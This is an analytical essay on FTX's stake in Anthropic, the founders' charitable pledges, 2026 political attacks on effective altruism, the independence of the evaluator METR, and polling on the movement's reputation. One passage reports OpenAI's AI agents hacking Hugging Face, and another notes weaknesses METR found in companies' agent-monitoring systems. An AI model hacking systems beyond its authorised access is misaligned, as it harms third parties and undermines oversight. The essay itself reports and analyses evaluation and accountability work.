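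The price was not obviously too low either. At $30 a share, with about 570 million shares outstanding, the buyers were valuing Anthropic at about $17 billion. They included a leading trading firm and a large foundation with good reason to study the company. If they had expected anything like a hundredfold rise in its valuation, competition between them should have pushed the price far above $30.

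Bankman-Fried's way of reasoning about risk would still have favoured keeping the shares. Suppose the managers had thought the holding would be worth either $43.3 billion or nothing by late 2026. A risk-neutral owner would have kept it if the chance of success was above $1.34 billion ÷ $43.3 billion, or about 3%. But a customer waiting for her savings is not risk-neutral, and should not have to accept a 97% chance of losing part of them for a small chance of a fortune. By keeping the shares, the managers would have gambled with the same customers' money as Bankman-Fried had, but under court supervision.

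As a compromise, the estate could have let willing customers take shares instead of cash. This would have been fairer to those who resented missing the gains, but hard to arrange. The March 2024 agreement required every buyer to be a "qualified purchaser", a legal category for investors with large fortunes, which would have excluded most of FTX's customers. The best criticism of the estate now seems to be that it didn't keep a small part of the holding. It sold about two-thirds of the shares in March 2024 and might have waited longer to sell the rest.

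### How the stake affected Anthropic's standing

FTX had received shares in Anthropic for its $500 million, and its creditors made a large profit on them, so the estate had little reason to ask Anthropic to return the money. Anthropic was therefore in a better position than the charities FTX had funded, such as ARC, which returned its $1.25 million grant.

This was fair under bankruptcy law, but the moral question is less simple. Anthropic got the money before any large technology company backed it, when OpenAI already had Microsoft and DeepMind had Google. Huxiu credits Bankman-Fried's investment with carrying it through this difficult period. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew where the money came from, but it probably would have grown more slowly without the money of FTX's customers, who never chose to help it and did not share in its later success. By November 2026, Anthropic could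 easily have afforded to compensate them for part of what they had missed. It had no legal duty to do so, but ARC had treated repayment as a moral question.

Anthropic's connection to FTX does not seem to have deterred investors. Amazon invested in Anthropic in September 2023, days before Bankman-Fried's trial and while the FTX estate still held Anthropic shares, according to Blockworks' *Is Amazon's investment in Anthropic a win for FTX creditors?*. In 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Sequoia Capital co-led that round, although it had also invested in FTX and had more reason than most to be wary of companies connected with it.

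The flotation is further evidence. Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its last amended prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold more than that, at $83. Tomlin (2026), in *LIVE*, noted that the company was likely to raise more than any company had before. Investors who doubted its honesty would probably not have paid more than it first asked, but they could have expected to make money without trusting its promises about safety.

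Customers were equally willing to deal with Anthropic. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This twelvefold rise is good evidence that the connection to FTX did not hurt the business much, though revenue might have grown faster without it. Most customers probably bought Claude because it was good at writing code and never thought about who had paid for its development, so their purchases are poor evidence of what they thought of Anthropic's founders.

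In the autumn of 2026, Fortune, Huxiu, EconoTimes and Basis Desk all covered the stake mainly as a missed fortune. They made Bankman-Fried or the estate's managers look foolish or unlucky, and presented Anthropic as the valuable investment they had missed out on. Anthropic's political opponents could still use the investment against it, but the damage among potential investors and customers was small and probably over by the time the estate sold the last of its shares in 2024.

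### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's IPO created great fortunes for its seven co-founders, early employees and investors such as Amazon and Google, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of this money may go to charity. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, the company has pledged 5% of its own, as KQED reported, and charities are preparing to expand.

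The founders were interested in giving before they were wealthy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, recalled that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, once spent a car ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Kaplan joked in 2025 that they had "so much largesse" to distribute.

At the closing price on its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion. If the company's pledge covers 5% of all its shares, it is worth roughly $87 billion. A foundation that spent 5% of that sum each year would give away more than $4 billion, four times the most that the Future Fund hoped to distribute in 2022. The founders' pledge to give away 80% would add about $14 billion for every 1% of Anthropic that they own.

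Nobody has promised all of this to AI safety, and some will surely go to health, poverty or science. But the field is so small that a minor share could transform it. One per cent of $87 billion is $870 million, over 20 times what the effective altruism movement spent on AI safety in 2019.

Most of the wealth was still in unsold shares after the flotation. Existing shareholders planned to sell fewer than 24 million of the 825 million shares in the original offering, about 3%. The company issued the rest as new shares to raise money for itself. Charities that hired staff in November 2026 because of the pledges were relying on the company's share price, much as the Future Fund's grantees had relied on the value of FTX.

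### Dependence on one company

In 2022 several dozen AI safety groups discovered that a donor's fortune could disappear in a week. If the same groups come to depend on donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares, a fall in the share price could cut all their budgets at once. Having many donors would not help much, because the seven founders and hundreds of employees own the same stock and would lose money at the same time. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the field's older donors, were also early investors in Anthropic, so some of their money depends on the company too unless they have sold their shares.

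Unlike FTX, Anthropic earns its revenue by selling a product and does not hold customers' savings, so its donors' money is much less likely to turn out to be stolen, and charities have less reason to fear a clawback. The shares also trade on a stock exchange. Bankman-Fried paid for grants as they came due, but a foundation that receives Anthropic shares can sell them the same week and buy something else. If a donor promises a charity $10 million over three years and sells enough shares at the start to cover it, a later crash does not reduce the grant. If the donor instead sets aside $10 million in shares and sells a third of them each year, and the price halves after the first payment, the charity receives only $6.7 million in total.

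A sudden shortfall is therefore a real risk, but donors can avoid it by selling their shares early. Some will not want to, because they expect the price to rise, and charities may be too polite to press them.

Critics also charge that effective altruism funds itself, and Anthropic's history gives them some support. Three donors to the movement, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, provided most of Anthropic's early capital. People who became rich through Anthropic may now give to many of the charities those donors used to support. The Future Fund had done something similar on a smaller scale, spending about a quarter of its money on effective altruism itself.

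It is not a scandal in itself that Anthropic's founders fund AI safety, since people usually give to causes they care about, as donors to malaria charities do. The complaint is also unfair if it means that the founders should keep their money. But AI safety groups have to make judgements about Anthropic. Some test its models for dangerous abilities, and others advise governments on how strictly to regulate it. Groups that take the founders' money may therefore have to judge whether their own donors' company is causing harm, which malaria charities do not have to do.

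The conflict is sharpest over the speed of AI development. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the prospectus, describes the company's central plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A charity that campaigned for a law against this would be trying to reduce the value of its donors' shares, and of any it held itself. The seven founders also keep a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they would have a large say both in what Anthropic does and in which of its critics can afford to hire.

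Defenders can answer that the founders want to know if their models are dangerous, and that the field could not hope for a better donor than one who worried about AI before it made him rich. They may well be right about the founders' motives, but the people the founders fund are still under pressure. A researcher can believe that Dario Amodei would welcome criticism and still soften a report in the month before her grant comes up for renewal.

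Selling the shares does not solve this problem, because a charity with cash still hopes for the next grant. Large unconditional endowments would help, since an organisation that never needs another grant can speak freely. It would be safer for groups that test Anthropic's models or help write the rules for them to take no money from the company's founders. These groups could look to governments, foundations without Anthropic shares, or the new donors whom Coefficient Giving is trying to attract, and the founders could still fund plenty of other work.

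## Political attacks over ties to effective altruism, 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from staff at the leading ones. In September 2026 the New York Post nevertheless described it as a group of "super-woke globalists" whom Dario Amodei had picked to save the world from AI. The article appeared during a campaign against effective altruism by Trump administration officials and their supporters. Bankman-Fried's name came up often in the campaign, though usually in passing, almost four years after FTX went bankrupt.

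### Earlier quarrels with Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, had been attacking Anthropic for about a year. In October 2025 he accused the company on X of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. In March 2026 he pointed out that officials who had worked on AI under President Biden had taken jobs at Anthropic. That post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

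Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks and another critic accused Amodei of wanting rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily follow them, which would shut out start-ups and open-source models. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said anything like this, and its head of communications called the claim "complete and utter nonsense".

Sacks also argued that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation that could make the United States less competitive. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes the charge. The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's warning about the "military-industrial complex" and implies that these groups benefit financially from the fears they spread. The groups did share a few large donors, but venture capitalists like Sacks also have a stake in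 the argument, since they can lose money when regulation slows the companies they own.

The administration's most serious quarrel with Anthropic was over the company's restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon wanted it to drop in early 2026. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, in Scharpf's words, "rushed to sign on". Trump then complained about "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" and told federal agencies to phase out its products over six months, according to a news report reproduced in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*.

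Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). He was angry because a supplier had refused his terms, not because of Bankman-Fried.

### The campaign of September 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He wanted each leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei named METR as an example, compared the arrangement to supervisors working inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it immediately.

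Trump rejected the warnings behind the proposal, telling Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". At about the same time, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the country would stay "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

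Effective altruists generally hold that a stranger abroad matters as much as a fellow citizen, which gave nationalists a reason to dislike the movement before the dispute over AI began. But the department posted its slogan only after AI companies had called for a slowdown.

The New York Post published *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) on 15 September. Barrabi claimed that METR's staff believed in open borders and that the group was less independent than it pretended. He connected METR to Bankman-Fried by saying that its roots led back to important effective altruists and that the movement's followers had once included Bankman-Fried, "one of Anthropic's biggest early investors". Both of these statements about effective altruism are true, but they don't establish the link between METR and FTX that they suggest together.

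Other conservative outlets soon joined in. The Daily Caller called the movement "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to eNCA. A Washington Examiner headline called effective altruism the "atheist religion of the global tech elite" (Carroll, 2026).

### The White House memo

A Trump political adviser who was not on the White House staff wrote the memo that circulated there in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, reported that the adviser had written it with Trump in mind. It was therefore meant to persuade the president and did not state his policy.

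The author wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp remark refers to effective altruists who think that shrimp may be able to suffer and should be farmed less cruelly. Other complaints concerned abortion, veganism, the value of people who do not yet exist, and rights for "digital minds". A passage on "the Anthropic knot" connected Amodei to the movement through his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, but the author did not directly attribute any of these views to him.

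Bankman-Fried appears in the memo, but Curi and Caputo found that its author did not link him to the complaints about animals, abortion or digital minds. This is surprising in a document meant to damage Anthropic, because he had supplied most of the company's early capital with stolen money, and most readers would find that more shocking than an interest in animal welfare. The author evidently thought that the best way to turn Trump against Amodei was to make Amodei seem culturally alien. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between the two men because, as one told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

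### Commentary that put Bankman-Fried at the centre

David Strom, a columnist at the conservative website Hot Air, argued in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (2026) that the people around FTX, Anthropic and the AI safety groups were essentially one clan. He recalled that Bankman-Fried had lobbied for cryptocurrency regulation and given heavily to Democrats, and thought AI executives were now making much the same arguments.

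Calling Bankman-Fried a "financial godfather" is fair, given how much of Anthropic's early capital he provided. The label "spiritual godfather" is wrong, because Amodei became involved with GiveWell in 2008, four years before Bankman-Fried had lunch with MacAskill. The comparison between the two men's lobbying is also weak, because established companies in many industries ask for rules that their smaller rivals would struggle to meet, without sharing a philosophy. Whether Amodei's proposals would have that effect depends on what the rules require, which can't be determined from FTX's history.

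Even Strom used the fraud mainly to argue against regulation. He wanted readers to distrust the groups that supported Amodei's plan for AI safety, and Bankman-Fried was the most disreputable person he could link to them.

### Critics outside the Trump camp

Some Democrats were just as hostile. One Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and dismissed their views on AI safety. The donor was a technology entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company, so this was not clearly a criticism from the left. Investors in both parties stood to lose money if fear of AI led to strict rules.

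Left-wing writers objected to effective altruism's rich supporters. The New Republic published Gyauch-Lewis (2026), *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in October. According to the article's summary, Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build. Meanwhile, conservatives were attacking the same people as a threat to American industry. Both criticisms can be true, because a movement can have left-leaning members and very rich donors. But they would lead to opposite policies, since someone worried about oligarchs would normally want stricter rules for AI companies.

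In her December commentary, Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, argued that effective altruists had repackaged the work of development economists. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee had tested anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials years before the movement began, and won a Nobel prize for it in 2019. She also accused Silicon Valley of "moral laundering", by which she meant using promised donations to excuse reckless business.

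Scharpf's two main examples were Bankman-Fried and Anthropic. Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama series about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, on the day Anthropic went public, and Scharpf used the coincidence to discuss the two examples together. Anthropic's prospectus had more than 90 pages on risks, including catastrophe for humanity.

Scharpf was right about who did the research, but a charity does not have to invent a method to use it well. Her criticism of the prospectus is odd, since a company that believed its product might be catastrophic would be behaving much worse if it hid this from investors. Her stronger point is that a promise to give money away later does not excuse harm done in making it. FTX illustrates this, and the same standard should apply to Anthropic's founders.

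### The replies

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired many of effective altruism's founders, answered the Department of War on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He pointed to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expected to save over 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also wrote that effective altruists had warned about AI a decade ago and that recent incidents had proved them right, though he did not consider himself a doomer.

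Singer's reply is a good answer to the charge about shrimp but a weaker one to the charge of putting foreigners first, because he does think that distance and nationality make no difference to whether we should save a drowning child. His reply amounts to a defence of that view, which many of Trump's supporters reject. Singer did not mention FTX, which was reasonable because his opponents had hardly used it in their attacks.

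The Centre for Effective Altruism responded by trying to explain the movement better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told AFP it was good that effective altruism had no leader, even if this meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He thought the movement was attracting notice because it had grown large enough to influence the world. Anthropic mostly repeated that it was not an effective altruist organisation.

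Singer's defence did little to help organisations like METR, because saving children from malaria does not show that an AI evaluator is independent of the company it evaluates.

### Whether METR is independent

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which announced in September 2023 that the team would leave, and it took its present name that December, according to METR. By then FTX had been bankrupt for more than a year, so it could not have given METR a grant. ARC left most of its own FTX grant unspent and later returned it, so at most a small part of that money could have paid for the team that became METR.

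METR lists donors that include the Audacious Project (a funding programme at TED), several large foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which is stricter than most charities' rules, but as METR describes it, the ban does not cover those companies' investors. Jane Street bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also recommends grants to METR, relies mainly on Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic. Some of METR's donors may therefore benefit financially if Anthropic does well.

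*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published the day after the New York Post's article, made the most detailed case against METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

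Gyges also objected to two sources of METR's support. AI companies give METR free use of their models, which Gyges thought was worth millions of dollars. METR had also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors had invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had meant the money for METR from the start but admitted having no proof.

The complaint about RAND is weaker than the one about free tokens. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it was about 14% of the total, and METR could survive without it. An evaluator has to use a company's model to test it, but METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. With $71 million in commitments, it could presumably pay for those tokens.

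Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. That timing reduces the concern but does not remove it, because talks about a board seat usually begin some time before the appointment.

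AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and that people who had worked at the leading companies were well suited to evaluating those companies' models. Both points are true and explain why the ties exist, but they don't make the ties harmless. Even a small profession can require people to recuse themselves from cases that involve their friends or relatives.

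Anthropic's standard in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. METR's broader test for its staff is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment if METR published every detail of a conflict of interest (quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026).

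Bak-Coleman, a researcher, thought many people would. He asked how we would feel if investors in oil companies funded the charities that paid for environmental inspectors, and staff moved freely among all three. He was concerned about this structure, not anyone's motives.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) then criticised a set of rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, for overlooking recent employment and pending job offers and for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To illustrate the gaps, Bak-Coleman imagined a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

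METR passes Anthropic's test on shares and money, apart from the tokens. It probably fails its own test for some of its staff, because many reasonable people would trust an investigation less if they knew an investigator's spouse was about to join the board of the organisation under investigation. METR could reduce the problem by keeping those staff off the relevant cases. It could also accept Gyges's suggestion and pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

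METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is more serious. Anthropic can withdraw that access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Anthropic can also censor what METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made, but readers had to trust its judgement about evidence they could not see.

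METR has published findings that the companies involved may not have welcomed. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had found several weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and in October it published similar findings about OpenAI. Both companies had agreed to the tests, so the findings are only moderate evidence that METR would publish criticism against their wishes.

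A government mandate guaranteeing METR access would do more for its independence than cutting its ties to effective altruism. A consulting firm with no connection to the movement would have the same trouble staying independent if Anthropic could end its access. The FTX collapse has almost no bearing on this problem, and neither Gyges's objections nor Bak-Coleman's depended on it.

### How much of the hostility came from FTX

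| Critic | Main complaint | Role of Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Effective altruism is at odds with American dominance in AI | None |
| Author of the White House memo | The movement's values are alien to most Americans | A mention, with no link to the main complaints |
| Barrabi, New York Post | METR is not independent | An example of the movement's followers |
| Strom, Hot Air | One clan is trying to control AI regulation | Central |
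| Gyges | METR cannot hold Anthropic to account | None in the main objections |
| Bak-Coleman | Investors in AI companies also fund their evaluators | None |
| Scharpf | Donations excuse reckless business | One of two main examples |

Regulation explains more of the hostility than FTX does. In 2024 Dean Ball attacked effective altruists for supporting California's SB 1047. In June 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, wrote an article asking Congress to require independent audits of AI companies. Anthropic's opponents disliked the proposal, and Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* promptly presented it as an attempt by Anthropic to capture its regulators, despite Ball's past criticism of the movement.

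Party politics helps to explain why Amodei was the main target, even though Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had also called for slower development. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy opponent because of his politics and his focus on safety, and he had already fallen out with the administration. Effective altruists were also convenient opponents because most of them leaned left. In a survey that Forlini cited, 70% did.

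Forlini reported that the administration also had commercial reasons, fearing that it would lose ground to China and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies had driven up. She described the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

Bankman-Fried's fraud was a small part of the reason officials made these attacks. Without it, Sacks would still have opposed regulation, Hegseth would still have wanted Claude without restrictions, and the memo could still have used the example of shrimp. FTX probably did make the attacks easier to write and more persuasive. Carroll's article was tagged with Bankman-Fried's name, and a later Townhall column, *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), was tagged with both his name and "fraud".

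### What the attacks changed

The government's most damaging action against Anthropic was the order against its products, but that order followed the dispute over weapons and came months before the September campaign. The Daily Signal also reported in 2026 that the administration had changed a plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher. The company's dispute with the government could explain the change as easily as any tie to effective altruism.

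METR is not known to have lost any work. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September, two weeks after the New York Post's article. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR the access Amodei had promised. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

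Anthropic was also working with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and SecureBio, a non-profit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It may have added a conventional business like Accenture partly in response to complaints about METR, since Curi had reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the companies. Anthropic did not give that reason, and no single evaluator of METR's size could have covered the whole company. METR had told the press it employed about 35 people, while Anthropic employed thousands.

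The administration's own policy even helped evaluators. By mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cited the accord on 16 November when it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that OpenAI had not given them the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

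## Public opinion and signs of recovery, 2022 to 2026

The Trump administration spent the autumn of 2026 attacking effective altruism, a movement most Americans had never heard of. In early 2025, only 1% to 2% of adults could show that they knew what it was. Surveys since the collapse suggest that FTX barely changed the movement's reputation with the general public, but that people who knew about both FTX and effective altruism thought considerably worse of the movement. The surveys are poor evidence about AI safety organisations, because they measured opinions of effective altruism and, at most, name recognition of a few organisations connected with it.

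### Students and the public after the collapse

Rethink Priorities commissioned a survey of roughly 1,200 university students between November 2022 and February 2023. Of these students, 233 had encountered effective altruism, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a summary of early surveys that Ben West published in June 2023. Only 13 of the 233, or 5.6%, mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what effective altruism meant or where they had first heard of it.

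The share of students who thought less of the movement because of FTX was probably higher. One of West's readers pointed out that neither question would identify most of them, since a student can define effective altruism correctly and still distrust it. The reader suggested asking students directly about any concerns or negative opinions.

Students who ran effective altruism groups were better placed to notice hostility. In May 2023 CEA asked some of them how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. The two who mentioned FTX said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

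Rethink Priorities also polled the general public before and after the collapse. About 99% of the people who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and attitudes to the movement may even have improved. But people who had also heard of FTX rated it about 1.5 standard deviations lower than those who had not, although this estimate was highly uncertain. If both groups' ratings followed bell curves of the same width, the average person who knew of FTX would have rated the movement lower than about 93% of those who did not.

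West concluded that most outsiders "can't be bothered to pay attention". But in the December 2022 survey of effective altruists, 43% of those who rated their satisfaction with the community for both before and after the collapse had become less satisfied.

### How pollsters check who has heard of the movement

In 2023 YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, which was almost certainly too high. Both words are common, so people can easily think they have heard the phrase, and some don't want to admit they haven't. Rethink Priorities had found the same problem in April 2022, seven months before the collapse, when it surveyed 6,130 people for *How many people have heard of effective altruism*. About 19% claimed to have heard of it, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks on that claim.

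In Rethink Priorities' Pulse surveys of American adults, which began in 2024, respondents first pick the terms they have heard of from a list. The list includes an invented term, "globally neutral advocacy", which 8% claimed to have heard of in 2024. Those who pick effective altruism then say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it and, if so, explain it in their own words.

Researchers judge these explanations by two standards. Under the looser one, a respondent only has to allude to the movement's main ideas. The stricter one requires a clear reference to a main idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to someone associated with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet do not count.

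Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the 2024 survey, explains how the researchers made the results represent the whole country. They recruited people to fill quotas, used a statistical model to estimate how people with each combination of age, sex, income, education and other traits would answer, and weighted the estimates by each group's share of the adult population. This works well for questions that thousands of people answered, but it helps much less with opinions of effective altruism, because only a few dozen respondents knew what it was.

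### The Pulse surveys of 2024 and 2025

*Pulse 2024* covers July to September of that year, and Rethink Priorities repeated the survey between February and April 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4,890 | About 5,600 |
| Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | 12% | 12% |
| Met the looser standard | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Met the stricter standard | Under 1% | About 1% |
| Positive, among those who knew of it | 70% (looser), 51% (stricter) | 65–70% |
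| Negative, among those who knew of it | 22% (looser), 38% (stricter) | 20–28% |
| Positive about a description, among those who had never heard of it | 64% | 57% |
| Had heard of FTX | 19% | 16% |
| Had heard of Bankman-Fried | 22% | 20% |

The apparent rise in approval under the stricter standard, from 51% to at least 65%, is probably noise. Only 39 people met that standard in 2024, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Rethink Priorities found no reliable difference between the two years.

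One reader thought the 2024 figures showed that people liked the movement less the more they knew about it. Rethink Priorities replied that the stricter standard measures how sure the researchers are that someone has encountered the movement, rather than how much that person knows about it. Anyone who mentioned its connection to FTX met the standard, even if they knew nothing else about it. All nine people who alluded to FTX had a negative view. Of the 39 people who met the standard, about 15 (38%) had a negative view, so leaving out those nine would reduce the negative share to about 6 in 30, or 20%.

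FTX therefore came up in more than half of the negative answers. But some of these nine people may have heard of effective altruism only because of the scandal. Without it, they would have had no opinion of the movement, so the movement may have gained critics without losing supporters.

People who had never heard of effective altruism read a short description of it that mentioned comparing charities' results and working on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. Approval fell by seven points between the surveys, mostly because more people were neutral. It fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats.

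FTX is unlikely to explain this decline, because these respondents did not know of the movement's connection to it and fewer Americans remembered the company in 2025. The second survey took place in the first months of Trump's new term, when his administration was cutting foreign aid. The cuts may have made helping strangers abroad a more partisan subject, although Rethink Priorities did not test this explanation.

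### Whether knowing about FTX lowered people's ratings

In 2025, among people who met the stricter standard, effective altruism's average rating was 4.4 for those who had heard of FTX and 5.6 for those who had not. Under the looser standard, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. If the two groups held the same views, gaps this large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time.

The written results omit the rating scale, but the answers included "slightly positive" and "very positive", which suggests a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. If so, people who knew of FTX were lukewarm about the movement on average, while those who did not know of FTX clearly liked the movement.

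The gap does not prove that FTX lowered anyone's opinion, because Rethink Priorities had no earlier ratings from the same people. Those who recognised the company's name had probably also read about Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, and some may have been suspicious of rich donors even before the fraud.

The nine people who mentioned FTX unprompted are better evidence of a causal effect, since they had evidently connected the fraud with the movement. Together with the gap in the earlier polling, their answers make it likely that FTX did some damage among people who knew of both. But there were too few respondents to tell how much of the 1.2-point gap was due to FTX.

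### What the public thought about AI safety

The 2024 Pulse survey is encouraging for AI safety. Rethink Priorities asked people about three attitudes to AI development, and they agreed most that AI could seriously endanger humanity and needed research, oversight, regulation or even a pause. They also showed some support for the view that ethical problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy deserve more attention than speculative dangers. They tended to reject developing AI as fast as possible. Republicans and Democrats gave the risks of AI similar importance, which was unusual among the causes in the survey.

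People were less keen to make AI risk a priority. They ranked it in the bottom half of ten causes by importance, well behind cancer research and mental health, but this was before the most alarming AI incidents of 2026. In October 2026, Singer cited a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the speed of AI development. Bankman-Fried's donations had evidently not discredited the cause with the public.

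Agreeing that AI is dangerous is different from trusting the organisations that work on it. Most people had no opinion of those organisations, and few can have lost trust in them or their leaders, because few knew they existed. In 2025 only 4% claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy and about 1% of 80,000 Hours, compared with 63% for Doctors Without Borders. In 2024 MacAskill and Nick Bostrom were about as well known as Jim Spacer, a fictional person Rethink Priorities had invented to detect false claims of recognition.

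OpenAI was the exception, with 62% recognition. But Rethink Priorities measured only whether people had heard of these organisations. When a reader asked for approval ratings too, it said it could probably add them.

### Whether the movement became better known in 2026

Effective altruism remained little known after the FTX scandal. Awareness stayed at 1% to 2% under the looser standard, although about a fifth of adults had heard of Bankman-Fried.

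Effective altruism received much more publicity in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies called for a slowdown and the administration turned against effective altruists. Gyauch-Lewis wrote that the movement had briefly faded into the background after FTX and was now back in the news "in a big way". According to Singer, The Economist put it on its cover in October as "this century's biggest idea". In November, *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) introduced it to French readers as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

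The movement almost certainly became better known among people who follow politics or technology. It is less clear whether the rest of the public noticed. The Pulse figures predate this coverage, and a magazine cover reaches far fewer people than two years of headlines about FTX did.

Singer also cited The Economist for the claim that effective altruism has majority support among people familiar with its ideas. The claim agrees with both Pulse surveys, so it is not a sign that opinion had improved. Singer gave no percentage or sample size and did not explain how the pollster decided who was familiar with the movement. If respondents only had to say they were familiar with it, most of those counted may have been approving of the words "effective" and "altruism".

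He contrasted this support with President Trump's net approval rating of minus 26. The comparison is unfair because nearly every American has an opinion of Trump, while the poll of effective altruism covered only people who knew about the movement, many of whom had probably sought it out.

### Signs of recovery

In November 2026 Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP that after several difficult years "we're on an up right now". According to eNCA, he cited attendance at the movement's EA Global conference in New York in mid-October as evidence, but the report did not include a figure. The obvious comparison would be with the previous October's conference in the same city, the subject of Levov's essay *Getting Good* (2026).

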